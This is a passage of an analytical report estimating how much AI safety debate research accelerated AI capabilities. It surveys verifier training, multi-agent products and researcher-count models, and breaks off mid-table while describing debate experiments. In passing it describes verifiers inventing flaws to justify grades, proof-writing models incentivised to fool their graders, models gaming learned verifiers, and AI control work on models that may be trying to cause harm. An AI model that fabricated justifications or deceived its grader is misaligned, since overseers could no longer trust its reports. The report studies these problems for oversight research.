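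That result qualifies the earlier point that labs can use a model's ability to detect flaws without making it explain them. If explaining a flaw helps the model detect it, a lab has a commercial reason to train explanations too. Zhang and colleagues credit Cobbe's group with popularising verifiers and also cite Lightman's group. Their paper appeared only a month after OpenAI's paper on prover-verifier games, which left little time for that paper to influence theirs.

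### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on the checker

An explanation helps only if the flaw it describes is real. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem of invented flaws when they trained a model to write mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final answer that a program can check, so DeepSeek needed a verifier that could read the proof itself.

Mathematicians graded a set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and predict its grade. If the true grade is *s* and the prediction is *s′*, its reward for the prediction is

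1 − |*s′* − *s*|

The verifier can still be rewarded for predicting the right grade for a bad proof while inventing the problems that justify it. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the problems are real and support the grade. They trained it on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate.

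The model that writes the proofs also grades its own work. Before this training, it tended to rate a proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weights the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. If the proof is worthless, the model gets 0.24 for accurately rating it as worthless and nothing for rating it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

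As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier confirm any problems the verifier reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human graders. Using a great deal of computation at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

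This arrangement partly resembles a debate. One output makes a claim, another objects, and a third tests the objection because the claimed flaw may itself be bogus, the reason Irving and colleagues gave in 2018. However, it has no sneaky prover and no weaker judge. The proof-writing model has an incentive to fool the verifier simply because the verifier's grade is its reward, and DeepSeek improved the verifier between rounds to keep up.

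Shao and colleagues cite none of the work on debate or prover-verifier games described here, and neither of OpenAI's papers on verifiers for maths. They point to Google DeepMind's gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad, which they call an "existence proof" that a language model can verify complex proofs. An engineer at DeepSeek may still have read the safety papers, or absorbed their ideas second-hand. But Shao and colleagues justify each component as a fix for a fault that would have shown up in training anyway.

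### The "universal verifier"

In August 2025, press reports claimed that OpenAI had developed a "universal verifier", a language model that uses various sources to check and grade another model's answers. This was supposed to let OpenAI extend reinforcement learning to subjects where answers are hard to check, and online commentators linked it to the company's own gold-medal result at the Olympiad. The reports were unclear about the technical details, and journalists may have misunderstood what they heard.

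OpenAI's own publications show that it trained verifiers for maths in 2021 and 2023 and experimented with prover-verifier games in 2024, but they don't show that it used any of these methods to train the verifier described in the press reports.

The description in those reports includes neither a sneaky prover nor a deliberately weak verifier, so a link to the 2024 paper is only inferred from the shared company and the use of a verifier in both. If anything, the description suggests a different method, because a grader that can look things up has an advantage over the model it grades, while the verifier in the 2024 paper was at a severe disadvantage. Having one model grade another was also common by then, so the paper isn't needed to explain it. The link is still possible, since a lab could train a well-informed grader against deceptive answers, but only an account from OpenAI of how it trained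 the verifier could settle the question.

### How much earlier

Debate research did not make trained verifiers available any earlier. The method was already working on maths problems in 2021, and two groups had found it at about the same time. Safety researchers' interest probably contributed to step-by-step supervision, and may have made OpenAI more willing to pay for 800,000 labels. But that interest was not in debate and would have existed without debate research.

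The remaining case is verifiers hardened against deliberate deception. DeepSeek published its proof verifier sixteen months after OpenAI's paper on prover-verifier games, but any head start was much shorter than that. OpenAI's method needed problems with known answers and had been tested only on grade-school maths, so in July 2024 nobody could have used it unchanged to grade Olympiad proofs. DeepSeek also trained its verifier without a sneaky prover. A reasonable estimate is that the safety work brought hardened verifiers forward by at most a few months, at one company, and only if OpenAI used it. The upper end of that estimate is more plausible if the universal verifier descended from the 2024 paper.

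Commercial demand is the main reason for keeping the estimate low. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained with rewards for correct final answers improved from poor to near-perfect scores on some maths competitions within a year. Once a lab has used up the problems with answer keys, it needs rewards for other tasks to make further progress with this method, and every lab faces the same shortage. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extended this training beyond maths and code by basing the reward on a language model's confidence in its verdict, although the model still compares each answer with a reference answer.

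Tasks without a reference answer remain difficult. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent attempts to score the individual actions of AI agents, where it is often unclear whether an action was right and the verifier has to estimate this from the eventual outcome. It also warns that models can game learned verifiers, and favors checks that a program can carry out. In 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues tried to address the same problem by using debate to decide which answers to reward.

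Because of the same demand, a lab would quickly adopt a safety technique that solved this problem, and the gain could be far larger than any from multi-agent debate so far. Even a head start of a month or two might then matter. But a long head start is unlikely with so many people looking for better rewards. They have much less reason to look for solutions that a person can check in 45 seconds if those solutions are less accurate.

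## Multi-agent systems released by frontier labs

Since 2025, several labs have released products that run many copies of a model on the same task. If debate research sped up frontier AI through multi-agent methods, its influence should be visible in these products. However, agents can work together without debating, either by dividing a task between them or by each attempting all of it and then settling on one result. Only systems whose agents argue over an answer resemble debate, and most of these products rely mainly on other methods.

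### Dividing the work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature of Claude, which answers complicated questions by searching the web and a user's documents. It works in five steps:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory, in case the work outgrows the 200,000 tokens it can take into account at once.
2. It starts several subagents, typically three to five, and gives each one part of the question.
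3. The subagents search at the same time and report what they find.
4. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to start more subagents.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the finished answer to their sources.

The subagents cannot coordinate with one another, so they cannot argue. Early versions of the system delegated work badly. The lead agent sometimes started fifty subagents for a simple question. When it asked for research on the semiconductor shortage without further detail, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers fixed this mostly by having the lead agent give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries.

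On Anthropic's own test, a team of cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by splitting up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more computation. Anthropic estimates that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. The company thinks these extra tokens are the main reason teams do better. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

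That figure is a correlation, and it comes from a different test than the 90.2%. One agent with four times the tokens also might not match the team, because it has to fit everything it reads into one context window, whereas each subagent has its own. Dividing the work may be the only practical way to use that many tokens on one question. So the gain may be real, but it doesn't come from agents arguing with each other.

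Moonshot, a Chinese company, also divides the work with its "agent swarm". Its model Kimi K2.5 acts as an orchestrator, which splits a task and hands the parts to subagents. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested Kimi and other models in this role and measured how much time they saved:

parallelism gain = time if the subtasks ran one after another / time actually taken

For example, if three subtasks take two, three and five minutes and run simultaneously, the gain is 10/5 = 2. Kimi kept the most subagents running at once, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Extra agents save little time if they wait for each other or repeat each other's work. Unlike most figures for these products, this comparison doesn't come from the company that sells the system, but it measures speed, not the quality of the answers.

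### A panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is harder to classify. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced it along with a test in which a doctor or an AI system asks questions and orders examinations before making a diagnosis. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of physicians with different roles. It also estimates what further examinations would cost and combines the answers of several models or several runs.

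The paper reports that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. It was also more accurate than the underlying models on their own, while cutting estimated medical costs by more than half. That estimate covers the costs of examining the patient and excludes computing costs. The figures come from the team that built both the system and the test.

The panel allows real argument because one simulated physician can object to another's diagnosis. But the assigned roles also divide the work, and combining several answers is close to voting. The headline results reflect all three, so they can't show how much of the gain came from disagreement. The developers designed the system with physicians and describe its strategies as physician-inspired. Doctors discussed difficult cases in groups long before anyone proposed debate between AI systems.

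### Comparing notes

xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025. It has several agents work on the same hard problem, and Axios (2025), in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, gave its price as $300 a month. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, explained the idea at the launch. As quoted in Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*, he said the agents work independently and then compare their work, like a study group. "Often only one of the agents actually figures out the trick," he said, and it then shares the solution with the others. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, he added that they don't settle on an answer by majority vote.

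This is close to the multi-agent debate of Du and colleagues. Musk's reason for it is also a good one, because he describes the situation in which voting does worst. Suppose that five agents each have a 20% chance of seeing the trick and otherwise all give the same tempting wrong answer. The probability that at least one of them sees it is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

but the probability that at least three do, so that the right answer wins a vote, is only 0.06. If the agents always recognised the trick once they saw it, comparing notes would solve two thirds of these problems and voting about one in seventeen.

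Tests by Ferreira and colleagues showed that agents are less reliable at this in practice. Recognising a good solution also doesn't require an argument. In this example, a single model that read all five answers and picked the best would do as well if it were equally good at spotting the trick.

Grok 4 Heavy is therefore best described as independent attempts followed by selection, perhaps with some discussion. xAI has since released a successor, which Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* describes as several agents collaborating in parallel on deep research. That description could fit either Anthropic's division of labour or Musk's study group. The price of Grok 4 Heavy shows that xAI expected some customers to pay a lot for more computation, but it only roughly indicates how many tokens the agents use.

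### Debate in Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist comes closest to debate. A scientist describes a research goal, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version in February 2025. According to Nature Asia, *Nature* published a later version of the paper on 19 May 2026. In its announcement that day, Google DeepMind (2026) said Co-Scientist "generates, debates, and evolves" hypotheses.

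Several specialised agents, all built on Google's Gemini models, carry out these steps:

1. The Generation agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses. One of its methods is to simulate a debate between experts over several turns, which ends with a refined hypothesis.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a scientific referee would, using web searches to check whether it is correct and new.
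3. The Ranking agent runs a tournament between the hypotheses. When two of the leading ones meet, it simulates a debate about which is better and then decides. Lower-ranked ones get a single quick comparison.
4. The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or improves the leaders. Its new hypotheses have to compete in the tournament like any others.
5. The Meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

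The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. In the standard formula, if hypotheses A and B have ratings *a* and *b*, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

so a hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time. Ratings then rise or fall depending on how each result compares with this forecast.

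The tournament's debates have two competing positions and a verdict, as in the 2018 proposal. But the Ranking agent both conducts and decides each debate, so the judge isn't weaker than the debaters. Google also didn't train the Gemini models further, so nothing rewarded them for winning. In the terms used earlier, this is mainly debate for answer generation. It does help a person with limited time decide which of many AI-written proposals to read, which is a purpose oversight researchers would recognise.

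### What the debates add

Gottweis and colleagues tested the tournament's debates separately, which is unusual for a system of this kind. They gave the Ranking agent pairs of ideas in which one was correct, and had it choose after either a simulated debate or a simple comparison. On 2,000 ordinary pairs, debate was more accurate than simple comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 1,800 pairs of highly rated ideas, debate was more accurate with both models.

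The debate prompt also nearly eliminated a bias. With the simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to pick whichever idea came second.

These advantages of debate matter most for the ideas at the top of the list, which the scientist will read, but they may not be large compared with the best alternative. Gottweis and colleagues do not report giving the two prompts the same amount of computation. It is also easy to counter a preference for the second idea by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, as the researchers did in part of their analysis.

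The evidence for the system as a whole is more mixed than its reputation suggests. On the GPQA science questions, the answer with the highest Elo rating was correct 78.4% of the time. As a baseline, Gottweis and colleagues used the average accuracy of the underlying Gemini models over 32 answers to each question. A majority vote among those 32 answers would have been a much stronger baseline.

The share of top-ranked answers that were correct rose from 70.9% to 75.4% with the Evolution agent's revisions, but this improvement may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11 percentage points.

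Experts also compared the system's outputs with those of three single models on eleven research goals, ranking the four from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist received the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

Laboratory tests were more encouraging. Human experts chose five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's thirty leading suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. In another test, the system took two days to propose how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. A team of scientists had already discovered the same mechanism but had not yet published it. Both results suggest that Co-Scientist is useful, but they don't show whether the debates were the reason or whether a single model with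 the same computing budget would have done as well.

Google has since released a second research tool, the AI co-mathematician. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a workbench in which mathematicians use AI agents to search the literature, run computations and prove theorems, which suggests a division of labour. In May 2026 it scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, which the team reported was the highest score of any system evaluated so far. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, and Astra may also benefit from several attempts at a problem. Still, the co-mathematician seems to have kept the record for only about four months. If the whole advantage of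 such a multi-agent system lasts only that long, the share that could be credited to debate research is very small.

### Where the designs came from

The companies' own explanations mostly refer to the way people work together.

| System | How the agents work together | What its developers compare it to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Research feature | Divide the work | Skilled people doing research |
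| MAI-DxO | Take different roles and combine answers | A panel of physicians |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Attempt the problem separately, then compare | A study group |
| Co-Scientist | Divide the work, with simulated debates | The scientific method |

Co-Scientist is the exception, because its developers do cite research on debate for oversight. The *Nature* version refers to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) when it explains the debates between leading hypotheses. Khan and colleagues studied in that paper whether debate between stronger models helps weaker judges reach the truth. Of the products discussed here, Co-Scientist has the clearest link to safety-motivated debate research.

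However, the citation supports only one step of the tournament, and Gottweis and colleagues don't explain whether the paper gave them the idea or they found it afterwards. If it did give them the idea, they would probably have used a simpler prompt to compare the leading hypotheses without it. The ranking would have been somewhat less accurate at the top, but the rest of the system would have worked the same way.

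Gottweis and colleagues credit games research for the general idea of spending more computation on each question. They name AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus, and they cite work on poker by Brown and Sandholm. Much of the system's vocabulary, including self-play, tournaments and Elo ratings, also comes from games. They cite an earlier use of Elo ratings to rank patterns of moves in Go.

The team seems to have come largely from medical and scientific AI. Tao Tu, one of the lead authors, had led work on an AI system that holds diagnostic conversations with patients. Other researchers had already built teams of AI scientists. Gottweis and colleagues describe their system as similar in spirit to the Virtual Lab, a 2024 system in which one model acts as the principal investigator and directs several specialists.

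Knowing about debate evidently doesn't lead a lab to use it where something simpler works. Amodei, who co-wrote the debate proposal, runs Anthropic, and few labs are better placed to turn debate into a product. Yet the system its engineers describe doesn't use debate, and they justify the design by search speed and the limits of a context window. To grade the system's reports, they tried several model judges but found that a single judge with a single prompt was more consistent and agreed better with people.

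None of this rules out the possibility that the labs borrowed from safety research. Anthropic's account is an engineering article and Musk's was a remark at a launch event, so it proves little that neither mentions debate research. Google published Co-Scientist's prompts and an outline of its program but not the full code, and even the full code would not show who first suggested a debate.

The timing is more informative than the citations. Multi-agent debate had been public since May 2023, about two years before Grok 4 Heavy. Even if debate research brought the method forward by a few months, labs would have had it well before then anyway. So something else must have determined when these products appeared, most likely the quality and price of the models. Anthropic argues that teams of agents become useful only once the individual models are intelligent enough, and that a task must be very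 valuable to justify using fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. It also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

Without debate research, all of these products would probably have come out when they did, or at most a few weeks later. This estimate is most secure for the systems that only divide the work, because they use nothing that debate researchers developed. It is less secure for Grok 4 Heavy, because little is known about how its agents compare their work.

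## How much a small research effort can speed up a large field

Tracing the origins of individual methods can miss an idea that passed from a safety researcher to a lab in conversation and was never cited. Comparing the size of debate research with the size of the whole field avoids this problem. If debate researchers are a tiny share of the people who advance AI, they probably account for a tiny share of its progress, unless their work was unusually useful to the labs.

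### The size of debate research

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on many branches of safety research, but gives no figure for debate. Its debate entry names three researchers, Rohin Shah, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, and a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The 2024 edition names the same three people, lists Google as the funder, and has a question mark in place of a headcount.

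Both editions estimate the staffing of closely related work in full-time equivalents, so twelve people who each spend a month of the year on a project count as one.

| Work | 2024 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| Using AI systems to supervise the improvement of other AI systems | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Proving that a safety method works if it has enough resources | none given | 5–10 |

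These branches overlap with debate. The 2024 review lists several debate papers under the second branch, along with CriticGPT and OpenAI's prover-verifier games. The third branch includes an argument for the safety of AI systems based on debate, and Irving is among the people listed there. The ranges are rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, so the apparent drop in the first row may not mean that anybody left.

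OpenAI's Superalignment team, which produced the prover-verifier games, had another 10 to 50 people, according to the 2024 review, though few of them can have worked on anything like debate. By 2025 the team had no named successor. The UK institute, by contrast, has set up a new alignment team. As Pfau (2025) describes in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, the team breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel, including some about debate. It also funds alignment research, so its headcount understates the work it supports.

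Debate research today therefore probably amounts to somewhere between ten and fifty people working full time. It was surely smaller in 2018.

Google pays for much of the work itself and has not announced how much it spends. Funding for AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work from models that may be trying to cause harm, gives a rough idea of the cost. The 2024 review lists nine full-time control researchers and $6.4 million in publicly announced funding over two years, or about $355,000 per researcher per year. At that rate, twenty debate researchers would cost about $7 million a year. Researchers at a large lab might cost considerably more, especially if they train large models.

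The number of capability researchers is harder to estimate because the term could cover only the people who train frontier models or everyone who publishes on machine learning. Arb Research estimates that the safety teams at five large companies make up less than 5% of staff in the highest case and less than 1% in the lowest. But staff includes lawyers and salespeople, so safety researchers may be a larger share of the companies' researchers.

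Counts of safety researchers vary just as much. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an older estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers in total. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 work in a single branch, adjusting models until their output is what people want. Most of them work on teams that prepare models for release, so they could equally be counted as capability researchers.

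### Why the effect should be small

Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, also did early work on training models with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Some people who worried about AI later blamed that research for making chatbots useful enough to sell. In 2023 Christiano replied that safety research should accidentally cause only a small part of total capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few and don't choose their projects to speed up AI. So many people already work on capabilities that each additional person also adds less than the one before.

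He roughly estimated that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Even adding 10% more people who worked directly on capabilities might speed it up by only 3%, because they would get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could overturn the general argument.

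One critic responded that Christiano's work was neutral at best if other people would have developed human feedback anyway, and that otherwise it accelerated AI and did harm.

Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters even if somebody would eventually have done it. By the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models would also have been neutral, since another lab would eventually have done it. He thinks most work in science and engineering affects the world by changing when and how things happen. If research does have a harmful side effect, one still has to compare the size of the harm with the benefit.

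This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it has a drawback for his side: anyone who claims credit for developing a safety method early has to accept that its commercial uses may have arrived early too. If the method was inevitable, the research may have sped it up by only a short time, but inevitability doesn't mean the research had no effect.

The critic also objected to comparing numbers of researchers. Most machine-learning researchers, the critic said, want small improvements on narrow problems and have no interest in building very general AI. The critic added that progress on capabilities is easier than progress on safety. Christiano replied that if capabilities progress is easy, it is easy for everybody, so safety researchers' share of it stays the same. That seems right, but it doesn't address the first objection. If only a few thousand people really advance the frontier, twenty debate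 researchers are a larger share of the relevant field than of machine learning as a whole.

### A rough calculation

The argument becomes easier to check as a formula. Let *n* be the number of debate researchers and *N* the number of people in the whole field. Let *k* be how much a debate researcher contributes to capabilities compared with the average person in the field, *d* a discount for diminishing returns, and *T* the length of the period in days. Then

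acceleration = *k* × *d* × (*n* / *N*) × *T*

For illustration, suppose that 20 of a field's 20,000 researchers worked on debate for eight years, or 2,920 days. They make up 0.1% of the field, so they would speed it up by about 0.1% of that time, or 2.9 days. Halving this for diminishing returns leaves about 1.5 days. If each of the 20 contributed ten times as much to capabilities as the average researcher, the speedup would be about 15 days.

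A discount of one half means that the speed of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so 1% more people gives about 0.5% more speed. Christiano's guesses are lower. A 3% gain from 10% more capability researchers corresponds to *d* = 0.3, and a gain of less than 1% from the same number of safety researchers puts *k* × *d* below 0.1.

All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

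| Debate researchers (*n*) | Whole field (*N*) | *k* × *d* | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 7 hours |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 7 hours |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 days |
| 20 | 20,000 | 5 | 15 days |
| 20 | 5,000 | 5 | 58 days |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5 | 146 days |

To get a speedup of several months, as in the last row, one has to assume that 50 people contributed as much to capabilities as 500 average researchers, in a field of only 5,000. They would have done a tenth of the field's work for eight years while studying something other than capabilities.

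The field size matters, but people disagree about *k*. It could easily be less than one, because a proof about an idealised judge, or an experiment on whether people can follow an argument, barely helps a lab build a better model. But *k* could be well above one for someone who trains verifiers.

The formula also weights all eight years equally, which probably makes the result too high. Christiano had expected debate, and methods that split hard questions into easier ones, to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He now thinks he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He considers this the best argument that the early work did little good, because researchers could have waited until the models were ready. The same reasoning applies to capabilities. If only the last four of the eight years count, the 1.5 days become about 18 hours.

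### One person can outweigh the average

Christiano guesses that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on human feedback and early language models, put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He calls these wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

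In a field of 20,000, the average researcher is 0.005% of the total, or 0.0025% after the same halving. An effect of 0.3% would make Christiano about 120 times as influential as the average one. If one person with his influence worked on debate for eight years, that would account for nearly nine days, compared with 1.5 days for all twenty average researchers. The average is therefore a poor guide unless we also know whether the group included anyone that influential, and what that person worked on.

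Irving is the obvious person to ask about for debate. When he joined OpenAI in mid-2017, he wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it using debate. He was also more convinced than Christiano that language models were the right place to do this. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models on human feedback. The team had to build a good deal of infrastructure, and it finished its first project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members then began that work, which grew into a separate team.

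So one man's interest in debate influenced OpenAI's commercial models, though not through any method in which AI systems argue. This may be the most important way debate research affected capabilities, but neither a count of debate papers nor a history of debate-like methods would include it.

But OpenAI would probably still have done this work without Irving's interest in debate, perhaps with a smaller team and some months later. Christiano had already tried human feedback on a language model in mid-2017, with help from Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, and had hoped to finish a full version in the first half of 2018. The early prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up, and he later judged that his schedule had been about two and a half times too optimistic.

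A bigger acceleration by people who cared about safety had even less to do with debate. Amodei has confirmed that the safety team he started at OpenAI did the company's work on scaling, the study of how models improve as they grow. The team thought forecasting trends in AI would help people take AI and safety seriously. Christiano believes that if safety-minded people did speed up AI, it was almost entirely by getting the field to spend money on larger models sooner, especially through GPT-3. He doesn't count this as a side effect of safety research, because the people involved knew they were making a large advance in capabilities. Either way, GPT-3 would still exist without debate research.

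### The dispute over ChatGPT

A technique developed by a few people can also have a large effect if it removes the only obstacle to a successful product. The best-documented dispute about such an effect is over whether human feedback removed that obstacle for ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within two months.

Another critic of Christiano's argument thought human feedback was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic also did not accept that this was bound to happen, because apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had set up training with human feedback, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

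Christiano disagreed about the cause. The model underneath ChatGPT was already much better than the original GPT-3, and he thought that training it to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as using human feedback. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decision to offer an easy-to-use chat assistant directly to the public. He also thought that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention, which supports his view that the release mattered more than the method. But this doesn't show how the public would have received an assistant trained without human feedback.

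Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, seemed to provide that test a few months later. The critic believed, based on someone else's guess, that Microsoft had trained it only to imitate good conversations. It behaved so badly that the critic thought it had no commercial future in that form. Others answered that Microsoft had trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without human feedback did not. The two sides may have read the evidence differently because human feedback might improve a typical answer only slightly, as Christiano thought, and still prevent the rare terrible answer that stops a company from releasing a product.

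The disagreement shrank once Christiano and the critic compared numbers. The critic had estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that the release of ChatGPT made artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can) arrive one to four weeks earlier. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, arguing that this money went more directly towards general AI than most investment does and that the race might have further effects.

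The critic credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks. That is roughly twenty to forty times the 1.5 days that the formula gives for twenty average researchers. If the critic is right, estimates based on averages can be badly wrong, and the row with *k* × *d* = 5 is too low for a technique that makes a hit product possible. On Christiano's view, the release and the underlying model account for most of those weeks, and human feedback for perhaps a few days.

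Debate has had no comparable success. The closest candidate is a verifier made robust to deliberate deception. If a lab already depends on such a verifier, and it came from oversight research, the expected acceleration is weeks rather than days.

When ideas spread without credit, their influence is hard to trace. That doesn't by itself undermine the average, which includes whatever debate researchers contributed by any route. Capability researchers also borrow from each other without credit, so uncredited influence would raise the estimate only if debate researchers' ideas spread unusually well compared with everyone else's.

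### How long until someone else has the idea

Averages are a poor guide to a particular method, where the speedup depends mainly on how soon a second group would have found it. Sociologists have long noticed that a second discovery often comes quickly. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a long list of independent inventions and discoveries in 1922, and Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently.

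The time between a first discovery and a second, independent one is usually shorter than the time the world would have waited without the first. Once one group publishes, other groups working on the same problem hear of the result and stop or change their projects, so the record contains only second discoveries by groups that were already close behind.

A small model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that after the first group finds a method, a second group would need *m* months on average to find it independently, with the same chance of success in every month. Suppose also that everyone gives up after three months because the news has spread. Then the chance that a second discovery appears at all is

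1 − e^(−3/*m*)

If the true delay *m* is 12, a second discovery appears in 22% of cases, and the average gap is about six weeks. If *m* is 2, a second discovery appears in 78% of cases, and the average gap is about five weeks. Because the gap is nearly the same when the delay is six times as long, the share of methods that more than one group discovers is much more informative about the delay than the time between discoveries.

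Most of the methods related to debate seem to have been developed by more than one group independently, including self-critique, multi-agent debate and verifiers for maths problems. However, there is no sign that more than one group came up with training a verifier against a deceptive prover.

In this model, three cases out of four would mean an average delay of about two months. That estimate is weak because it relies on only four cases, which weren't chosen at random, and on the assumption that news takes three months to stop a competing project. If it took six months, the same share would mean a delay of about four months. The groups also weren't fully independent, because they had all read much of the same research.

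The case in which no other lab made the same discovery is harder to interpret. Other labs may have needed years to think of a deceptive prover, or they may have had no use for one, in which case a long delay would not have slowed the field.

Delaying one method delays AI as a whole by much less. If a method provided 2% of the field's progress while it was new, having it two months later would set the field back by a little over a day. If it provided 10% and arrived a year later, it would set the field back by about five weeks.

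## What safety researchers learned from debate that others did not look for

Debate research probably sped up AI by no more than days or weeks. Whether the research was worth that speedup depends on what people learned from it. Researchers who study debate for oversight usually measure whether a judge who knows less than the debaters can tell which of them is right. A lab that can score its models against an answer key has little reason to measure this.

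Such a result would be less valuable if the work also made the debating model more capable, because the work would then have sped up AI development somewhat. It would also be less valuable if people outside safety research found the same thing, because it would have become known anyway.

### Judges who have not read the story

Parrish and others found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tried longer debates in which the judge could ask questions. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from the university's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and defended different answers to a hard question about it. The judge, who had not read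 the story, saw only their arguments and some short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. Her score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she asked for another round. Going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the score, enough to pay for three more rounds. She therefore did best by reporting what she really believed and stopping once another round was unlikely to teach her much.

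Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy imitates the worst outcome of training on human ratings, a model that has learned only to sound right. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of those after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The first kind of mistake should become rarer as debaters become more skilful, and the second more common as consultants do. Oversight needs a method that keeps working as models get better at arguing, and these results suggest that debate might be one. However, debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, which Michael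 and colleagues suggest was because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or at deceiving.

The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit with models as debaters, mainly GPT-4 Turbo. The debates used the same kind of story questions and had three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. Some judges were language models that could not see the story, and others were people who had passed a training and test phase.

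| Judges and debaters | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | | 74% | 84% |
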